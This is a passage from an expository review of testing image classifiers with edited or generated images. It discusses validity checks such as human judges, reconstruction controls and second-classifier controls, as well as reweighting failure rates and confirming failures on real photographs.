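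$$w' = \kappa\,w_0 + (1-\kappa)\,w_g$$

Here $w_0$ is the original code, $w_g$ is the code from the other class, and $\kappa$ is a separate weight for each layer, so the search can give a blue car the colour of a white truck without its shape. The search looks for images to which the classifier gives two labels with equal confidence. Human assessors judged more of Mimicry's images valid than of DeepJanus's or SINVAD's. But if a classifier is good, the images that confuse it are likely to confuse people too, in which case there is no clear mistake to report.

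*Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) presents LATTE, which replaces the repeated search with a single step. LATTE encodes the starting image and an "anchor", a real image from another class, and moves the first code 30% of the way towards the second. It then replaces the result with the nearest entries in a fixed list of learned codes, which is meant to keep the image plausible, and decodes those entries into the test image. With equal budgets, LATTE changed one MNIST classifier's output 2,982 times on average, compared with 2,451 for Mimicry and 322 for SINVAD.

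Nobody looked at these images to confirm their labels. The team counts every changed output as a failure but says it doesn't treat these changes as definite errors. In place of human judgement, it used DINOv2, a network that converts images into lists of numbers, to measure how far each image had moved from its original. The average distance on MNIST was 0.112 for LATTE, 0.135 for SINVAD and 0.159 for Mimicry. A smaller distance makes it less likely that the correct label has changed, but can't rule it out, because a single short stroke can turn a 3 into an 8. Moving further towards the anchor produced more failures and greater distances. Past the halfway point, the images increasingly resembled the anchor, so some of the extra failures may be correct answers.

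Duan and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't need the original label. They gave each generated image to two classifiers and counted disagreements. If the image is valid and has one correct label, at least one of the classifiers that disagree must be wrong. On MNIST, the classifiers disagreed on LATTE's images 2,756 times in 10,000, compared with 718 for CIT4DNN and 264 for SINVAD. The classifiers' error rates are 0.96% and 1.33%, so they can disagree on at most 2.3% of the ordinary test images. LATTE's rate of 28% may mean that it finds many real weaknesses or that many of its images are ambiguous, and only people looking at the images could determine which.

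### Checks that work, and what they cost

Asking people is the most reliable check in these studies, provided they are asked the right question. Ratings of naturalness, like those for Fader Network edits, don't show whether the label is still right, and removing faces that look fake, as Balakrishnan's team did, discards some valid tests. Asking which label fits, with "none of these" among the answers, is better. Merabishvili's judges saw the intended class before answering yes or no, so they may have accepted a doubtful 5 because they had been told it was a 5.

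Confirming failures alone costs little, because people need to see only the images that changed the classifier's output. In the example at the start of this section, that means 28 faces out of 1,000. Two judgements per face, at the 1.2 cents that Balakrishnan's team paid per rating, would cost 67 cents. Checking all 1,000 faces would cost $24, but would also uncover the two overlooked mistakes. Medical images would cost far more to check, since the judges would have to be doctors.

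When a search reports thousands of failures, testers can estimate how many are true by having people check a random sample. If people confirm 35 of 100 sampled failures, the share of true failures among all those reported is probably between 26% and 44%. But testers can't tell which of the unsampled failures are true, so they shouldn't use them as training data with their old labels.

*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) describes a compromise called HiL-TV, which compares each original image with its altered version using several measures of image difference. A small classifier trained on these measures predicts whether the alteration is legitimate. When the classifier's confidence is below a threshold chosen by the tester, a person decides instead, and the classifier learns from the answer. Raising the threshold lets fewer bad images through but requires people to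 judge more pairs.

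## Do failures on edited images predict failures on real ones?

Suppose people have checked a set of faces edited to add glasses and confirmed that every face is valid and still smiling. If the classifier outputs "not smiling" for some of them, it is wrong about those images, but it may not make the same mistake on real photographs of people wearing glasses.

A classifier may fail on edited images but not on real ones because it reacts to traces of the decoder, such as a slight blur or a regular texture that people don't notice. The failing combination of attributes may also be so rare that the mistake has almost no effect in use. A classifier can also pass every test and fail after release if the generator can't produce the variations that cause trouble in practice, such as faces lit strongly from behind.

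### The reconstruction control

To measure the effect of decoder traces, a tester can run the classifier on the original photographs, their reconstructions and the edits. Suppose its accuracy is 97%, 93% and 85% (the figures are invented). The total drop of 12 points then splits into two parts:

$$97 - 85 = (97 - 93) + (93 - 85) = 4 + 8$$

Encoding and decoding account for 4 points and the edit for the other 8. A tester who compared the edited images directly with the photographs would attribute all 12 points to the edit, overstating its effect by half.

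The 8 points still include the effect of any artefacts that appear only when an attribute changes, such as a smear around the new glasses frames. The reconstructions don't contain these artefacts, so the control can't detect them.

In *LANCE*, Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) used this control on ImageNet classifiers. Their program writes a caption for a photograph, and a language model changes one thing in it, such as the breed of the dogs pulling a sled. A diffusion model then edits the photograph to match the new caption. The program rejects caption changes that would affect the correct label. They started with 50 photographs from each of 15 classes for which classifiers rely heavily on context. As a baseline, they also replaced random words in the captions.

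| Classifier | Originals | Reconstructions | Random word changes | LANCE edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

Reconstruction changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so it explains almost none of the drop of 4.2 to 8.0 points on the edits. But the edits differed far more from the originals than the reconstructions did. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is 0 for identical sets, was 13.6 for the reconstructions and 55.4 for the edits. The requested changes account for some of that difference, and editing artefacts may account for some of the rest.

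Edits that make the original label wrong could matter more. Fifteen people judged a sample of 50 edited pictures and found the original label still plausible in 95% of cases. If the same holds for the whole set, the other 5% could explain up to 5 of the 5.8 points that ResNet-50 dropped. The main results also don't include new, real photographs with the same changes, such as schnauzers pulling a sled.

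The size of the reconstruction effect depends on the classifier. In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the background, size, position and direction of animals in 4,352 ImageNet photographs. As a control, they added noise to the pictures and removed it without requesting a change. This lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 2.0 points, compared with 13.4 points when they made the background more complex. For a CLIP classifier not trained on ImageNet, the drops were 4.9 and 15.3 points. A tester therefore has to repeat the control for each classifier.

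### A second classifier as a control

In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) added a different control when they tested classifiers of chest X-rays. They trained a "weak" classifier on data with a known flaw: all the X-rays with COVID-19 came from one collection and all those without it came from another. The classifier could therefore learn to tell the collections apart by their markings instead of recognising the disease. The team then used a diffusion model to remove the signs of COVID-19 from X-rays in the first collection while leaving the markings in place, so the correct answer for these 2,774 edited images was "no COVID-19". They also trained a "strong" classifier on X-rays with and without the disease from the same source.

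A second experiment concerned pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead. Only 16 real test images showed a drain without a pneumothorax. The team made more than 600 such images by removing the pneumothorax and keeping the drain.

| Task | Classifier | Real test images | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Weak | 99.1% | 5.5% |
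| COVID-19 | Strong | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax | Weak | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax | Strong | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The strong classifiers didn't fail on the edited X-rays, so the edits can't have damaged the images so badly that no classifier could interpret them. This is better evidence than a reconstruction control alone, because it comes from tests on the edited images themselves. The edits could still have introduced artefacts that affect only the weak classifiers. The real and edited accuracies also aren't fully comparable, since the edited sets contain only disease-free images and the real sets contain images with and without disease.

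The same team showed how much a result can depend on the editor. A program for outlining lungs scored 95.5 on healthy X-rays, where 100 means perfect overlap with the correct outline. It scored 93.9 after RadEdit added fluid to the lungs, but 80.1 at best when LANCE's editing method was used to request the same change. LANCE had moved the borders of the lungs, so the original outlines were no longer correct, and a tester who used only LANCE would have wrongly blamed the outlining program.

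### From failures on edits to failures in use

A failure rate over edited images is an average over the attribute values that the tester chose. The failure rate in use is an average over the images that the classifier actually receives. If $c$ is a combination of attributes, $p(c)$ its share of real images and $e(c)$ the classifier's error rate on it, then

$$\text{error rate in use} = \sum_c p(c)\,e(c)$$

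Suppose a tester makes equal numbers of edits for four combinations (with invented figures):

| Combination | Share of edits | Share in use | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No glasses, no heavy makeup | 25% | 80% | 2% |
| Glasses only | 25% | 6% | 6% |
| Heavy makeup only | 25% | 13% | 5% |
| Both | 25% | 1% | 20% |

The error rate on the edited images is 8.3%, but it falls to 2.8% when each combination of attributes is weighted by how often it occurs in use. Faces with both attributes account for most of the errors on the edited images but only 0.2 percentage points of the weighted rate. The weighting assumes that each combination has the same error rate on edited images as on photographs, so it corrects for how often the combinations occur but not for the effect of decoder traces.

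It also doesn't help with images that the editor can't produce. If 2% of real faces are strongly lit from behind and no edit produces that lighting, the classifier could get all of them right or all of them wrong. The error rate in use could then be anything from 2.8% to 4.8%.

*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) analyses this problem for whole images instead of a few named attributes. It weights each generated image by the density ratio $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$, where $p$ is the density of real images and $q$ the density of generated ones. If this ratio never exceeds $M$, the error rate on real images is at most $M$ times the error rate on generated ones. The largest ratio in the table is $80/25 = 3.2$, which gives a limit of 26%, a correct bound but too loose to be useful.

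If some real images have no chance of being generated, the ratio doesn't exist for them and no such limit holds. Odunlami's team expects this for VAEs and GANs, because these models build large images from short codes and so can produce only a small fraction of all possible images. It is less clear whether this also applies to diffusion models. The team considers it hardly possible to verify in realistic settings that a model can generate every real image.

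Weighting can't correct for the deliberate selection of failures either. *ImageNet-D* (2024) is a test set made by generating images with diffusion models and keeping those on which several vision models failed. Low accuracy on such a set is partly a result of the selection. A search over attribute values also selects failures, even when classifiers correctly classify most randomly edited images.

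### Failures that researchers checked on real images

The most direct evidence comes from collecting real images with the feature suspected of causing failures. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to generate pictures from the text "a photo of a plate in the grass". An ImageNet classifier recognised the plate in only 2% of them, which seemed to show that grass backgrounds caused it to fail.

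The team then fitted a new "word" for plates to ImageNet's photographs, so that the diffusion model would generate plates resembling those the classifier had learned from. Putting these plates in grass lowered accuracy only from 90% to 75%. ImageNet's plates usually hold food, whereas Stable Diffusion's ordinary plates were almost always empty. When the team used its own method to generate empty plates, accuracy fell to 6%. The team also photographed real plates with and without food, on a table and in grass, and presented the classifier's outputs on these photographs as further confirmation that emptiness caused the failure.

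The first test had found a real weakness but suggested the wrong cause. A tester might have expected the classifier to fail on plates of food in grass, but it mostly got those right and failed on empty plates. Edits to face images can mislead testers in the same way if their side effects aren't measured.

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) checked failures found by searching for pictures on which two classifiers disagree. The search starts with a generated picture of some class, then adjusts the diffusion model's starting noise and text vectors to raise one classifier's confidence in that class and lower the other's. One classifier was a version of CLIP that compares pictures with class names, and the other was a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet. The search showed that CLIP labelled waffles as "waffle iron", stone bridges as "steel arch bridge" and spoons on wooden tables as "wooden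 spoon". It also labelled pictures of a bar in outer space as "space bar", the class for the keyboard key.

The team then searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images, for real examples and presented two for each error. CLIP gave the wrong label a confidence of at least 0.94 on all six images of waffles, bridges and spoons. For "space bar", its confidence was 0.81 on one image and 0.40 on the other, so that finding is weaker.

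These examples show that the errors also occur on images the generator didn't make, but not how often, because the team looked for matches. The search method also compares images with text, much as CLIP does, so it may have returned a disproportionate number of images that CLIP misclassifies.

Rueckel and colleagues found that pneumothorax classifiers do worse on real X-rays that show a drain but no pneumothorax. Pérez-García's team later reproduced this weakness with edited X-rays. The agreement supports the method, but the team already knew which weakness to look for. They caution that a change in performance on edited images doesn't necessarily indicate real-world performance, because the edits may be poor.

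The cases above are selected examples, so they don't show what share of failures on edited images recurs on real ones. To measure that share, researchers would have to draw a random sample of failing edits, collect photographs with the same combinations of attributes, and count how many of the failures recur.

### Comparing generated and real test sets

Several studies compare whole test sets instead of single failures. Most of them use images generated from scratch rather than edited from photographs, so they provide only indirect evidence about edits.

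Accuracy on generated images is sometimes close to accuracy on real photographs and sometimes very different. In *GenSyn10* (2026), classifiers trained on real CIFAR-10 photographs correctly labelled up to 96.86% of pictures from newer generators. In *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025), an ImageNet classifier ranked the correct label in its top three for about 83.4% of real cat and dog photographs but only 14.7% of generated ones. *Data Safety* (2026) compares two generated test sets with real photographs of the same kinds of animals and vehicles. Results on one set were largely similar to those on the photographs, but results on the other were worse for many classes and classifiers. Each generated test set therefore needs its own comparison with photographs before anyone relies on its accuracy figures.

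A tester choosing between classifiers needs to rank them correctly, even if the measured accuracies are off. Odunlami's team had four recent generators recreate ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, 32,200 pictures in all. They trained networks of 90 designs on generated pictures and tested them on both generated and real ones. For each generator, designs that made more errors on generated pictures also tended to make more errors on photographs. The relation was strongest for Qwen-Image, where the error on generated pictures accounted for 92% of the variation in the error on photographs. *Differentially Private Diffusion Models Generate Useful Synthetic Images* (2023) also reports similar rankings on real and generated test data for CIFAR-10. The networks in both studies were trained on generated pictures, whereas a tester usually starts with a classifier trained on photographs.

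*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reports the accuracy of networks each trained on pictures from one of 13 generators, both on new pictures from the same generator and on real ImageNet photographs. The three networks that were most accurate on generated pictures were the three least accurate on photographs. One of them, trained on Qwen's pictures, scored 97.9% on generated pictures and 9.9% on photographs. Each network was tested on a different set of generated pictures, so this result doesn't contradict the rankings within a single generator, but it does show that scores on pictures from different generators aren't comparable.

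Rankings can also change with the type of edit. Li and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on pictures with altered textures. It did better than an ordinary ResNet-50 on photographs with added noise, blur and similar defects. But when they shrank the animals to 5% of the picture, it lost 24.2 points of accuracy, while the ordinary network lost 21.3. Both tests are artificial, so they don't settle which network is better on unedited photographs.

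Even similar error rates don't guarantee the same diagnosis. Balakrishnan's generated faces and the parliamentary portraits suggested different causes for the same classifiers' errors.

### Retraining as evidence

If edited images reveal a real weakness in a classifier, training on them should reduce that weakness. Testers therefore often retrain the classifier on edited images and present its improvement as evidence that the failures were genuine. The strength of this evidence depends on which images they use to measure the improvement.

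Better accuracy on more edits from the same model proves little about accuracy on real photographs, because the classifier may have learned to handle the traces that model leaves in its images. It could recognise a decoded picture by its texture and apply a different rule to it. Odunlami's team showed that a classifier can do this, and so perform very well on generated pictures but very badly on real ones. They found that a network could distinguish the two kinds almost perfectly, then trained a classifier on generated pictures with correct labels and real ones with reversed labels. Its error rate was as low as 0.5% on generated pictures and 99.25% on real ones. The team says such a classifier would almost certainly never arise in normal training.

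In the retraining experiment with DETECT, accuracy improved on generated pictures. Accuracy on CelebA was already so high that it could hardly rise, so the experiment doesn't show whether retraining helped with real faces.

Li and colleagues provide better evidence because they measured an improvement on real photographs, which decoder traces can't explain. Tests on their edited images had indicated that ResNet-50 was sensitive to backgrounds, so they randomly replaced the backgrounds of some training images. Accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.0% on ImageNet's validation photographs and from 65.7% to 67.2% on ImageNet-v2, a newer collection of photographs.

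The improvement still doesn't confirm the diagnosis. Accuracy on the edited images rose by 1.3 points, slightly less than on ordinary photographs, so the new training may have improved the classifier generally rather than corrected a particular weakness. A stricter experiment would retrain a second copy of the classifier on the same number of reconstructions, or on edits of an unrelated attribute, and compare both copies on new photographs that test for the suspected weakness. If only the copy trained on the relevant edits improved, that would support the diagnosis much more strongly.

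### Photographs and simulators

A tester can avoid decoder traces by collecting photographs of rare cases. Using a simulator also avoids them, but the images then have the limits of computer graphics.

| Method | Control | Realism | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute edits | One attribute at a time, with possible side effects | Close to the original photograph, but with decoder traces | Low per picture once the model exists, plus label checks |
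| Staged photographs | High for anything people can arrange | Real | High for every picture |
| Photographs found online | Low, because other properties vary too | Real | Low to find, but people must check them |
| Simulator | Direct settings for pose, lighting and background | Often visibly artificial | High for each 3D model, low for each further picture |

ObjectNet is the best-known example of staged photographs. Workers photographed objects in their homes, varying the background, rotation and viewpoint. The images cover 313 classes, mostly household items. Vendrow and colleagues point out that staging photographs gives strong control but takes a lot of time and money, and may be impossible for subjects such as polar bears.

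Even real photographs don't necessarily isolate an attribute. Li's team argues that ObjectNet's pictures differ from ImageNet's in general, so it is hard to tell whether a drop in accuracy comes from the changed attribute or from the new source of pictures. Web searches can also introduce other differences. When Vendrow's team searched for plates with utensils, nearly all the plates it found were empty.

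In a simulator, the tester sets the scene directly and knows the correct label. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built *3DB*, a simulation framework for testing vision models, and report that their findings carry over to the physical world. They checked this by rebuilding simulated scenes with real objects, according to Augustin and colleagues. But the user first needs a 3D model of each object, and faces would require models with realistic skin, hair and expressions.

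Collecting photographs takes less work when edits have already suggested what to photograph. Suppose a classifier errs on 2% of ordinary smiling faces and on 20% of edits that combine glasses with heavy makeup. The tester could photograph 50 smiling people with both. If the true error rate for such people were 20%, the classifier would have a 98% chance of failing on at least five of the photographs. If it were only 2%, the chance would be 0.3%. Fifty photographs are therefore enough to distinguish a weakness of that size from the ordinary error rate, though not to measure it precisely.
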